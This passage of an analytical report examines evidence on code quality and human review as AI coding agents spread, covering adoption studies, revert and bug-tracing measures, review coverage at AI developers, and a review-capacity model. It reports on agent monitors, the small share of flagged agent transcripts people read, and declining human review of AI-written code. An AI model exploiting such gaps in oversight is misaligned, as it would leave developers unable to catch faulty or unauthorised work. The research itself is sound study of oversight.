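chances to find a defect. Chances that fall to the same reviewer are not independent. If each person meets six known defects and a fifth of the variation lies between people, the requirement doubles to 340 chances, or 57 reviewers per group. It takes about four times as many people in total, roughly 450, to find out whether the drop is 15 points larger for AI-written code than for human-written code. Butler and colleagues recruited 447.

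## Code quality after open-source projects adopted AI coding tools

Until someone runs an experiment like that, the best evidence on whether more faults get through review comes from comparing projects that adopted AI tools with similar projects that didn't. Public repositories keep every past version of the code, so researchers can measure the code as well as how people handled each pull request.

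### Projects that adopted Cursor or coding agents

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. It dated adoption from the first Cursor configuration file in each project, in most cases between August 2024 and March 2025. It compared them with 1,380 projects that never adopted Cursor but, judging by their past activity, were about as likely to do so.

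Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, applied the same method to coding agents. A project counted as an adopter from the month of its first agent pull request, usually in mid-2025. They matched 606 comparison projects to the 401 adopters with no trace of an AI editor, and 73 to the 117 adopters that had used one before agents arrived.

Both studies used difference-in-differences and measured quality with SonarQube, a program that examines code without running it. It warns of possible bugs, security problems and hard-to-maintain code. Its complexity score adds points for every branch and loop, and more for nesting, and the studies total it over the whole codebase. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

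| Average change after adoption | Cursor | Agents as first AI tool | Agents after an AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +3% | +36%* | +3% |
| Lines added per month | +29%* | +77%* | −6% |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30%* | +18%* | +19% |
| Code complexity | +42%* | +35%* | +43%* |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7% | +8% | −1% |

Projects that adopted Cursor sped up only briefly. They added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but the gain was gone after two months. The gain lasted longer in projects whose first AI tool was an agent. These added about three times as many lines as expected in the month of adoption, and 49 to 109% more than expected over the following six months. Projects that already had an AI editor when they adopted an agent had only a short rise in commits. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that these projects had already got most of the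 benefit of AI. The projects were also much more popular, with a median of 423 stars against 68 for the agent-first projects, and a large project may not be able to merge agents' work any faster.

He and colleagues tested whether the Cursor projects slowed down because their code had become worse. By their model, the 42% rise in complexity would cut added lines by about 22% (1.416^−0.718 = 0.78). Complexity would have to more than quadruple to cancel Cursor's initial boost, so worse code can't be the whole explanation. They also suspect that many developers tried Cursor, got frustrated and stopped using it. In months when people were still editing the Cursor files, projects kept some of the gain in speed.

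### More code or worse code

The increases in warnings and complexity lasted, but both measures are totals, which grow whenever a codebase grows. He and colleagues therefore fitted another model that accounts for codebase size and the previous month's score. In that model, Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings and raised complexity by 9%. They conclude that faster growth produced much of the increase in warnings, and that code written with Cursor was also more complex in itself.

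This seems right for warnings. For complexity, however, the 9% is the effect within a single month, given the complexity of the month before, and not what remains of the 42% after allowing for growth. The total effect depends on how much of any increase carries over to the next month. If half did, the monthly effects would build up to about 19% (e^(0.086 / 0.5) = 1.19).

Complexity rose by 43% in the projects that moved from an AI editor to agents, without any clear growth in added lines. This looks like stronger evidence of worse code, but part of the rise probably had another cause, because complexity in that group was already significantly above its expected level two months before the first agent pull request. The group is also small, and its 19% increase in warnings is compatible with anything from a 5% fall to a 49% rise.

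None of this is strong evidence about code review in particular. Half of the Cursor projects had three contributors or fewer and no more than 18 pull requests in their history, so many of them had hardly any review that adopting Cursor could have weakened.

### Written instructions for AI tools

These averages may hide large differences between projects. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) went back to the projects that had adopted agents and checked whether each kept files of written instructions for its AI tools, such as coding standards or rules the agent must follow. Of the 509 projects they could still trace, 273 had such files by November 2025 and 236 had none. Their main comparison covers only projects whose first AI tool was an agent, because very few of the others lacked instructions.

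| Average change after adopting agents | No written instructions | Written instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Code complexity | +52.7% | +26.7% |
| Static-analysis warnings | +24.1% | +14.0% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +15.4% | +14.2% |
| Commits per month | +37.6% | +27.5% |
| Lines added per month | +48.1% | +68.7% |

Projects with instructions added more code than projects without them, but their complexity rose only about half as much. Both increases in complexity are clearly different from zero, but the gap between them could be due to chance. It is about 1.3 standard errors if the two estimates are treated as independent, and chance alone would produce a gap that large nearly one time in five. If the instructions did cause the smaller increase, a few pages of text would be an easy remedy.

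The timing is a bigger problem, because only 3.8% of these projects with instructions had committed any before the month in which they adopted agents, and instructions can't have kept code simple before they were written. Projects with instructions were also more popular, and they may have used better models or reviewed code more strictly. Conversely, some teams may have written instructions because their code was getting worse, which would hide part of any real benefit. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues present the result as a hypothesis to test, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

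The reanalysis also fits poorly with the original study. It found that duplication rose by 15% and 14% in its two groups of projects, but Agarwal and colleagues found a rise of only 8% when they analysed nearly the same projects together. The combined figure should lie between the figures for the two groups, so the estimates must depend a good deal on how the researchers set up the comparison. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu worked on all three studies, which used the same method and quality measures, so agreement between the studies is weaker support than agreement between three separate teams would be.

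### Changing code that someone else wrote with AI

Extra complexity matters mainly if it makes code harder to work with. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether code written with AI is harder for other developers to extend, using a two-phase experiment in late 2024. In the first phase, 76 developers added a feature to a small Java web application, 39 with an AI assistant and 37 without. In the second, 75 other developers each received one of the finished solutions at random and had to extend it without AI. Nearly all the participants were professionals.

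| Code received in the second phase | Developers | Median time to extend it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written with AI | 40 | 136 minutes | 106 to 180 |
| Written without AI | 35 | 173 minutes | 118 to 210 |

The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.56), with a 95% interval from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower with the AI-assisted code. The quality of the extended code, scored with a metric from Borg's employer, CodeScene, also did not differ significantly.

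The experiment could have missed moderate harm from AI use. Borg and colleagues wanted 128 people in the second phase but had 75. That gave them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.66 standard deviations, a 57% chance for 0.5 and a 17% chance for 0.2. Nearly half of all participants did not finish in one sitting, so many of the times are their own estimates. Two-thirds of the developers set aside for the second phase never submitted a working solution, and if bad code made people give up, the recorded times would not reflect that. Developers also chose whether to use AI in the first phase, but the AI group had more Java beginners, which should have made its code worse if it had any effect.

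The findings of the experiment and the Cursor study can both be right. Each solution in the experiment was a single change to a small application, and only those that passed the acceptance tests went on to the second phase. The typical AI-assisted solution was no longer than the others, with a median of 123 added lines against 166. In a real project, small increases in complexity can accumulate over months, and the tests may be much weaker. The experiment also took place before agents that write whole pull requests became widespread, so its reassuring results apply mainly to code that a developer wrote with an assistant and then checked.

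### Measures closer to an escaped defect

None of the measures so far counts faults that got past review. A static-analysis warning marks a pattern that may be harmless, and anyone who runs the tool can see the warning before merging. Complex code makes later mistakes more likely, and duplicated code may require the same fix in several places, but a program with a lot of both can still work correctly.

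*Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) used SonarQube to compare code before and after projects merged 1,210 bug fixes written by agents. Most of the new problems in the merged code concerned maintainability. Likely bugs were less common but often severe. The study had no human bug fixes for comparison, so it can't show whether agents' fixes add more problems than human fixes do.

Other measures come closer to escaped defects, each with its own gaps.

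| Measure | Why it is closer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Revert | Someone decided to undo the change | Misses faults that people repair in place, and includes reverts for other reasons |
| Later bug fix linked to the change | Someone found a fault and repaired it | The link may be wrong, and people find more faults where they look harder |
| Incident linked to the change | The failure affected users | Rare, and teams differ in what they record |
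| Vulnerability traced to the change | Someone confirmed a security fault | May take years to surface |

Incidents matter most to users, but incident counts are unreliable, as the inconsistencies among Faros's figures showed. Most of the evidence for public projects comes from reverts and linked bug fixes.

### Reverts of agents' code

Revert rates give little evidence that agents' code is generally worse than human code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) follows 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days after merging. Projects reverted Codex's pull requests at about half the human rate and Devin's at about 1.3 times the human rate. The study found no detectable difference between the human rate and the rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code.

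Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, looked at commits instead of pull requests, which greatly changes which agents appear in the data. They found 850,157 commits by Claude Code in public repositories by late 2025, whereas the AIDev dataset contains only 5,137 Claude Code pull requests. Some of those commits may have gone straight into a project without a pull request to review.

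| Agent | Agent's commits that were reverted | Human commits that were reverted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% |
| OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% |

Khosravani and Mockus suggest that OpenHands does worse because people often use it in brand-new projects, where they experiment more. The other two agents could equally look better than they are because of the kind of work they are used for. Reverts are also a crude measure of quality. They stayed stable at the company that tried to double its output, even though He and colleagues found much lighter review there.

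### Bugs traced back to merged changes

Researchers usually trace bugs with a method called SZZ. It starts from a commit whose message mentions a fix, finds the lines the fix changed, and attributes the bug to the earlier commit that last touched those lines.

Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, applied SZZ to 2,275 merged agent pull requests and 2,275 human ones from the same Python projects and periods. They divided the time each project had used agents into four equal parts. In all four, a smaller share of agent pull requests than of human ones contained a commit that SZZ identified as introducing a bug. The difference was statistically significant only in the last part, and it was tiny there.

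SZZ makes many errors, which tend to make real differences look smaller. In an earlier test, the version that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues used found 67% of the commits that had introduced bugs, and only 39% of the commits it flagged had actually introduced one. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 human pull requests and 150 of 1,000 agent pull requests introduced a bug. With those error rates, SZZ would flag about 172 and 200, so the agents' rate would look only 16% higher when it was really 50% higher. With fewer than 600 pull requests per group in an average stretch, the study would probably miss a 16% gap. Still, agents had the lower rate in all four stretches, so a large undetected problem is unlikely in these projects.

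The study also found that the agents' rate fell over time, and suggests better models and more experienced reviewers as reasons. A simpler explanation is that people had less time to discover faults in later changes. This doesn't affect the comparison with human pull requests from the same period.

Khosravani and Mockus used a simpler version of SZZ, and their result looks much more favourable. For each bug fix by a person, they checked whether an agent had made the previous commit to the same file. They divided the share of such cases by the agent's share of all commits in the project. A ratio of 1 means that the agent's commits preceded bug fixes as often as expected by chance. The ratio was 0.33 for Claude Code, 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider.

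The weak point is that they counted only fixes by people. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) reports that the same agent wrote 69.6% of the verified fixes to agents' merged pull requests, while people wrote 89% of the fixes to human ones. People therefore wrote at most 30.4% of the fixes to agents' work. If an agent that makes a small share of a project's commits caused exactly as many bugs per commit as people do, counting only human fixes would give a ratio of about

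0.304 / 0.89 = 0.34,

which is almost the figure for Claude Code. The two studies cover different agents and kinds of contribution, so the close match is partly luck. But a ratio of a third is what one would expect if agents mostly clean up after themselves, and it isn't good evidence that they cause fewer bugs.

*Who Finishes the Job?* also reports the least favorable results for agents of the studies covered here. Within 30 days of merging, 22.9% of agent pull requests had a follow-up that looked like a fix, and 4.5% had one that was verified as a fix. The odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same repositories. If the 4.5% rate applies to those repositories, about 45 of every 1,000 agent pull requests had a verified fix, compared with about 28 of every 1,000 human ones.

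Half of the fixes in those 30 days came in the first week. That would fit a pattern where a developer merges an agent's change, notices a problem and tells the agent to fix it. Such faults did get past whatever review there was. But fixes take so little effort with agents that developers may also fix small things they would once have left alone, which would raise the count even if no more faults got through. General busyness could also account for some of the gap, as it seems to have done at the company with the doubling target.

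Agents' merged changes receive quick follow-up fixes more often than human changes do, but reverts and SZZ bug tracing show no general disadvantage for agents. This suggests that agents' changes more often need a small early repair but have serious faults about as often as human changes, although none of these methods would detect a modest difference in serious faults.

### Longer changes or weaker review

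Longer changes usually contain more defects, so more defects escape even if reviewers miss the same share. A higher rate of fixes per pull request therefore doesn't by itself mean that reviewers have become careless. If defects are proportional to lines of code, agent pull requests about 1.6 times as long as human ones would account for the whole gap in verified fixes, even if the code were equally good and reviewed equally carefully.

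Whether agents' changes are longer than people's depends on the sample. In LinearB's commercial data, the median agent-written pull request was more than three times as long as the median unassisted one. Khosravani and Mockus sampled 41 commits by OpenHands and 58 by people in the same projects, and found that the median commit added 52 lines for OpenHands and 28 for people. But in Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' matched sample, agent and human pull requests did not differ significantly in length. Length could therefore plausibly explain a gap in some projects, but probably not in others.

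The effects of longer changes and weaker review are also hard to separate, because reviewers seem to find a smaller share of the faults in larger pieces of code. Suppose the code has as many faults per line as before, but changes become 1.5 times as long and reviewers miss 50% of the faults instead of 40%. The number of faults that escape review per change then rises by a factor of 1.5 × 1.25, or about 1.9. Counting escaped faults per changed line removes the 1.5 and leaves the 1.25 due to weaker review. Part of that 1.25 may be due to the longer changes, so a team might reduce it by splitting its pull requests, even if reviewers read no more carefully.

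Mazloomzadeh and colleagues collected comment counts and bug links for the same 4,550 pull requests but report them separately. They could use these records to check whether, among changes of the same length, those without comments led to more bugs. Reviewers tend to comment on changes that worry them, so even a small excess of bugs in the uncommented group would be a bad sign.

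## Review of code at AI developers

Companies that develop AI use it heavily to write their own code, so strain on review should show up there early. Their internal review records are private, but many also develop software in public. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield analysed 2,135 public repositories belonging to 224 organisations. They included every public repository of the 179 organisations that mainly develop AI, but only the AI projects of the other 45, which include Google and Microsoft.

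The researchers compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in use, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. The repositories merged about 54,000 pull requests in the first quarter of 2024 and 162,000 in the second quarter of 2026, partly because more repositories were active. The comparison has a single baseline quarter and does not cover waiting times or defects.

### Coverage held except for high-volume accounts

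The researchers put 42 accounts in a separate group, which they call "fleet operators", because each had used automation to merge at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. They did not check whether AI wrote the code.

| Merged pull requests | Human review coverage, early 2024 | Human review coverage, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No detected AI use | 77.5% | 78.8% |
| Detected AI use | none detected | 71.2% |
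| High-volume accounts | 49% | 19.8% |

Coverage of pull requests without detected AI use stayed near 80% throughout. Coverage was typically about 8 points lower for those with detected AI use, though the gap ranged from 1 point in December 2025 to 18 in February 2026. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted repositories by their number of active core developers; the June figures were 78.1% and 78.2%. The pooled gap therefore seems to come from repositories that merge many AI-written changes relative to their number of developers.

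The 42 high-volume accounts explain nearly all of the decline in review coverage, because their share of merged pull requests grew from 5% to 15% while people reviewed fewer of them. Overall coverage, calculated from the monthly figures for all three groups, fell from 76% in early 2024 to 68% in June 2026. Without those accounts, it fell only from 77.5% to 77.1%.

Even this decline is smaller in established projects. In the 332 repositories that were active in every quarter of the study, people reviewed 44% of the high-volume accounts' pull requests in June 2026, compared with 49% in early 2024. These repositories merged about 52% more pull requests a month than before, and their overall review coverage rose slightly, from 76% to 78%, so growth on that scale evidently didn't force them to stop reviewing. At the company that He and colleagues studied, by contrast, pull requests tripled and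 coverage fell by 21 points.

### Fewer comments on much longer changes

The number of human comments per thousand changed lines fell much further than coverage. In early 2024 it was 3.96. By June 2026 it had fallen to 46% of that level for pull requests without detected AI use and to 36% for those with it. (Both percentages use the same 2024 baseline, since the researchers detected no AI use in that quarter.)

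Reviewers may have commented less, or the changes may have grown. The published totals make it possible to separate the two:

comments per pull request = comments per thousand lines × thousands of lines per pull request.

| Human-reviewed pull requests | Mean changed lines | Comments per thousand lines | Comments per pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 366 | 3.96 | 1.45 |
| June 2026, no detected AI use | 603 | 1.82 | 1.10 |
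| June 2026, detected AI use | 772 | 1.44 | 1.11 |

Reviewers left about a quarter fewer comments on each pull request than in 2024. The comment rate would have fallen by the same proportion if changes had stayed at 366 lines, and the rest of its decline comes from longer changes. Length also explains the difference between 46% and 36%, because reviewers left nearly the same number of comments on both kinds of pull request.

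A longer change with the same number of comments may well have had less scrutiny per line, but a few very large pull requests can distort these means. The researchers counted generated files and copies of outside code, up to 20,000 lines per pull request. If 99 pull requests change 100 lines each and one adds a 20,000-line generated file, that file makes up two-thirds of all the lines. A few more such files would sharply lower the number of comments per line, even if reviewers read just as carefully. Median lengths, or a count without generated files, would be a better guide.

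Comments per pull request fell by a quarter. This measure doesn't depend on length, so it is better evidence that people wrote less. Part of the drop may be due to AI reviewers raising problems first. The researchers tracked AI reviews separately but don't report how common those reviews were.

### Why both groups changed alike

By October 2025, the comment rate on pull requests without detected AI use had already fallen to 72% of its 2024 level. Detected AI use accounted for only 3% of pull requests submitted that quarter, so either much of the AI use went undetected or something other than AI-written code was reducing comments.

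The researchers found traces of AI in 17% of the pull requests submitted in the second quarter of 2026, but the true share is very likely higher. Some tools, such as the command-line version of OpenAI's Codex, leave no trace by default, and the method found no AI use in early 2024, when developers were already using chatbots and autocompletion. False positives from ambiguous branch names have little effect, since requiring firmer evidence lowers the share by only 0.11 percentage points.

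The output of individual developers also suggests that some AI use went undetected. The researchers followed 337 regular contributors through all four quarters. The median amount of code submitted per quarter grew from 6,260 lines to 17,720. The median tripled among contributors with some detected AI use, but it also grew to 2.3 times its earlier level among those with none detected.

A rough calculation shows how far hidden AI use could explain the results. Assume that purely human changes still average 366 lines and 1.45 comments, and that undetected AI-written ones resemble the detected ones. For the "no AI" group to average 603 lines, 58% of its pull requests would have to be AI-written:

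(603 − 366) / (772 − 366) = 0.58.

That share is large but not absurd for AI projects. At that share, however, the group should average about 1.25 comments per pull request, and it averaged 1.10. Hidden AI use could therefore account for the longer changes, but even at this high level it would explain only a little over half of the fall in comments.

Reviewers' shared workload could explain the remainder. Reviewers with more code to read may write fewer comments on all of it, whoever wrote it. Comparing AI-written with human-written pull requests from the same month would then miss most of the effect, as happens when adopters and non-adopters share a queue. The data would look the same if reviewers had started settling questions in chat, so the similar fall is consistent with a general loss of attention but doesn't establish one.

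The sample may also exaggerate the change. The researchers left out organisations with almost no visible AI use because they could not tell whether those organisations avoided AI or hid its traces. Projects that did avoid it would have been the most useful comparison group.

### What the laboratories publish

Public repositories may be a poor guide to how AI companies handle their internal code. The companies' own figures come mainly from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* and *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), and from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports a figure from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

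| Published figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| AI generated 75% of Google's new code (April 2026) | Who wrote the code |
| Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged (May 2026) | Who wrote the code |
| Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's research and development work (August 2026) | How independently AI works |
| Claude succeeded without correction in 76% of Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks (May 2026) | Outcomes and steering during the work |
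| People intervened in over half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks at OpenAI (six months of 2026) | Steering during the work |
| An AI reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai | Detection by an AI reviewer |
| People check about 50 records of agents' work at Anthropic a week, out of about 100,000 flagged | Human checks on agents' behaviour |

None of these figures measures how people review code. The companies have not published data on review coverage, waiting times or comment rates for their internal work.

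### Code written by AI

The authorship shares depend on what each company counts. Anthropic's figure is the share of lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude. The company considers this figure conservative, because its attribution has gaps and the remaining lines include automatically generated code. Its leaders have estimated 90% or more, also counting scripts and experimental code.

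Google also states that engineers approve the AI-generated code. This suggests that a person is involved in each change, but the statement would be true whether engineers read the code carefully or just approved it without comment.

The volume of code is a better measure of the pressure on reviewers. According to Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but reviewers still have to deal with all of the code. If engineers review one another's work and read no faster than before, someone who used to spend five hours a week on review would now need forty. Anthropic reports that human review has already become a bottleneck and predicts that it will limit AI development if people can't keep up.

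Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes before they merge. The company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents. Of the published figures, this is the closest to a measure of defect escape. In Pereira and colleagues' test, the best AI reviewers also found about a third of the known defects. Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms its reviewer raised, or whether incidents have become rarer since it came into use.

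Some first-hand accounts describe lighter human review. *Comprehension Audits* cites Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, who in July 2026 placed Anthropic at a stage of AI adoption where reviews are automatic and people step in only by exception. It also quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". These remarks describe individual habits, but they don't show how much merged code has gone unread.

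### Work that Claude leads

The 26% figure uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a high-level request and a person "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026, Claude investigated how people and AI carried them out, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation.

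By these ratings, Claude led under 1% of the work in February. In August, AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. Moderate rating errors would not erase a rise this steep, although a model from the same family may make the same misjudgements as the first.

The definition of "leads" includes human approval, but the 26% figure doesn't measure how closely people check the work before approving it. A researcher could approve a task that Claude led after reading every line or after glancing at a summary. *Comprehension Audits* makes the same objection and proposes that auditors test whether staff understand the work they are responsible for.

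The same September release, also reported by IT之家, gives figures on human checking. Anthropic's real-time monitor blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions in August. Another system examines completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. People read the 50 or so with the highest priority, or about one in 2,000. This ratio measures human oversight of dangerous or unauthorised behaviour, but an agent could write faulty code without doing anything that such a monitor is meant to catch.

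### Why interventions are a poor substitute for review

Anthropic reports that its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less often than a year ago. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. Another Claude model classifies a session as successful only if Claude completed the task without needing correction.

Staff may correct an agent less often because it makes fewer mistakes or because they notice fewer of them. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 40 of 100 tasks, and staff notice and correct 30 of them. A year later, they correct 15 in another 100 tasks. If the agent now makes 20 mistakes, staff still notice three-quarters of them and miss 5. If it still makes 40, they miss 25. The intervention rate is 15% in both cases. Anthropic's judge model may catch some of the mistakes that staff miss, but the company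 doesn't report how many.

OpenAI's results show that people remain involved in longer tasks. A classifier sorted agents' tasks by how long they would take a person, and OpenAI counted human interventions in the tasks with a clear outcome. More than half of the successful tasks in the 4-to-8-hour range had at least one intervention. An intervention might correct a serious error or just answer a question. Interventions happen while the agent is working, whereas code review examines the result, so a task with no interventions could still get a thorough review afterwards.

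OpenAI also reports that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. At that ratio, staff couldn't follow all of the agents' work as it happened, even if they did nothing else. A researcher who spent two hours of an eight-hour day checking agents would have less than five minutes for each hour of agent work (120 minutes / 24.8 hours). The ratio doesn't measure how much code there is to review, because an hour of agent time may produce a large change or nothing at all.

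Outside assessors have been able to publish little to fill the gap. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic gave METR extensive access and METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

### More than a day's work in a day

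OpenAI develops its Codex coding tool in a public repository, so outsiders can see how much work the company's engineers submit there. Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long each merged pull request would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. It took the median of the three estimates and added up the hours for each of 41 core contributors on each day they worked.

In the second quarter of 2026, 8.2% of these working days (about 69 of 844) produced changes that would have taken at least 24 hours by hand. The share was 2.0% a year earlier, but that was only 2 days out of 101. The third quarter of 2025 is a better baseline because its sample is larger, with 3 such days out of 422 (0.7%).

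These estimates are rough. For the median pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI treats the results as an upper limit on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built things differently.

That objection matters less for reviewers, because they receive the code that engineers submitted. If review takes one hour for every eight hours of unassisted writing, a ratio chosen only for illustration, then a day's code that would have taken 24 hours to write unassisted gives a colleague three hours of review. The estimates cover only the work of producing the changes, so they show how review work could grow but not whether anyone at OpenAI did that review.

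## What the measurements imply for forecasts of human oversight

Most forecasts about who will check AI-written code start from the observation that AI tools produce code faster than people can read it. Forecasters disagree about whether this will slow development, end the rule that a person reviews every change, or lead people to read code in less detail.

### What the forecasters expect

Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* on 4 June 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. In the essay, Anthropic expects people to stop writing code and only review it once AI-written code is as good as theirs. If they can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, Anthropic predicts that "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development". Many of its staff already consider AI-written and human-written code about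 equal in quality, and the company says it has already run into a bottleneck in human review. It is still unclear whether review will limit AI development as a whole, and Anthropic gives no date or measure for judging this.

Monperrus argues in *The End of Code Review* (2026) that coding agents have already made mandatory human review unnecessary, because they can serve every purpose of review, including finding defects and spreading knowledge, at lower cost. The paper also argues that human review of agents' code has no future, because reading a plausible change on a screen is a poor way to find subtle errors and the number of reviewers can't grow as fast as the code. It therefore recommends that a second agent review what the first one wrote, and that people step in only when the agent is uncertain or the change crosses a set risk threshold.

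The paper's title is stronger than its proposal, under which people would still approve high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which someone must be legally accountable. The paper has no new data, and much of its evidence concerns how well agents fix reported bugs, which is a different skill from noticing unreported ones.

The opposing view is that people will keep reviewing code, but for design and intent. One developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues expected automation of the small checks to allow "much richer higher-level review". In their survey, 71% of respondents said their reviewing had already moved in this direction, though that doesn't predict how long it will last. Organisations have already adopted opposite rules. Newman and colleagues cite the software company StrongDM, which instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans", and guidelines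 from the security group OWASP and the operating-system project Debian that require human review of every pull request.

The two camps agree that people should spend less time reading code line by line, but disagree on whether a person should look at every change. Monperrus proposes that people judge architecture in design documents and dedicated meetings instead of in individual pull requests. That requires a design stage before the code exists, but more of Newman and colleagues' respondents said that authors now discuss design less in advance than said they discuss it more.

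Whether Anthropic's forecast holds depends on review policy as well as reading speed, because a shortage of reviewers slows development only where changes have to wait for review. At the company that tried to double its output, average review time rose by only about 12%, while the share of pull requests that nobody reviewed nearly tripled.

### A simple model of review capacity

A one-line model makes it easier to see what happens when code outgrows reviewers:

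coverage = reviewers × capacity per reviewer / volume.

Coverage is the share of pull requests that receive a substantive review. Capacity is the number of pull requests per month that each reviewer reviews with a written comment, and volume is the number that arrive per month. The equation is true by definition because capacity is calculated to make it balance. The assumption worth testing is that capacity stays roughly constant as volume grows.

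He and colleagues provide the figures for such a test. The table indexes the company's numbers of pull requests and reviewers to 100 in early 2025.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 | If volume doubles again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 | 620 |
| Reviewers | 100 | 150 | 150 |
| Coverage by substantive review | 39% | 21% | 10.5% |
| Pull requests with a substantive review | 39 | 65 | 65 |
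| Pull requests without one | 61 | 245 | 555 |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the share that received a substantive review fell from 39% to 21%. People therefore gave substantive reviews to 3.1 × 21 / 39 = 1.67 times as many pull requests as before. There were 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each one handled about 1.1 times as many. If volume doubled while the number of reviewers and the number of pull requests each one handled stayed the same, coverage would fall from 21% to about 11%.

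The calculation is only valid if the starting figures describe the same period. He and colleagues measured the growth in volume, and apparently in reviewers, against January to April 2025, but they give no date for the 39%. Coverage among merged pull requests peaked at about 48% before the mandate. Starting from that figure instead gives 3.1 × (21 / 48) / 1.5 = 0.9, a decline of about 10% per reviewer. Starting from a peak exaggerates any later decline, so the true change is probably between this result and the one based on 39%.

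The number of pull requests each reviewer comments on is a more direct measure, and its median also held steady, at about three a month throughout. The averages are much noisier. A few very busy reviewers raise them every March and April, and the comparison ends in April. The data therefore support the conclusion that capacity was roughly constant, but they can't show whether it rose or fell slightly.

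The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which a count of pull requests doesn't reflect. If those that drew comments grew in proportion, each reviewer now covers about 1.1 × 61 / 35 = 1.9 times as many lines in substantive reviews. Reviewers are either reading faster or reading less of each change, so review may have weakened more than the fall in coverage suggests.

### A limit or a choice

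A constant number of reviews per person doesn't prove that people can't do more. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes oversight capacity, meaning the expertise, staff time and tools available, from the oversight an organisation achieves, which can fall below capacity because of cost or negligence. The capacity term in the model is actually the amount of review people did. At this company, the merging target and automatic approval probably account for some of the fall to 21%, so the model may fit the data partly for the wrong reason.

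Developers could also spend more of their time on review. Monperrus cites research in which developers at large organisations spent 10 to 15% of their hours on it. If they stopped writing code, as Anthropic expects, and reviewed full time, reviewing capacity would grow 7 to 10 times, roughly matching the eightfold growth in code per engineer that Anthropic reports. The real gain would be much smaller, since somebody has to direct the agents and few people can read code attentively all day. It would also happen only once, whereas the volume of code can keep growing.

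### A rougher check on public AI projects

The repositories in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* allow a second, weaker test. By the second quarter of 2026, the median regular contributor submitted 2.8 times as much code as in early 2024. If each person had kept writing the same number of review comments, comments per line would have fallen to about 35% of their earlier level (1 / 2.8). They fell to 36% for pull requests with detected AI use and to 46% for the others. This implies that each person wrote between 0 and 30% more comments, which is similar to the company's result.

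The close match is partly luck, because the two quantities measure different things. The growth in output is a median for 337 people and includes everything they submitted. The comment rate pools the merged pull requests that people reviewed across all the repositories, so a few very large changes can lower it without affecting the median contributor. Output covers a full quarter, while the comment rates are for June alone. The calculation also assumes that the number of people writing comments grew at the same rate as the number submitting code.

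The model poorly predicts whether anyone reviewed a change at all. In the repositories that were active throughout the study, monthly merges rose by about 52%. With the same reviewers and constant capacity, the share of changes that got any human review should have fallen from 76% to 50%, but it rose to 78%. These projects may have gained reviewers, and approving a change without comment takes so little time that people can easily do it more often. Human comments on specific lines were much rarer, appearing on only 20 to 26% of pull requests outside the high-volume accounts.

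Other public projects moved in the opposite direction from the company. In the data of Agarwal and colleagues, the share of merged agent pull requests without human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 to near the human rate of about 14% by early 2026. Their theory of code review is that AI can make review better or worse, depending on reviewers' expertise and how the team organises review. The theory is untested, but it explains the difference between the company and these projects better than a fixed review capacity does. The projection of 11% therefore applies to a company that keeps working as this one did, not to software in general.

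### What would break the projection

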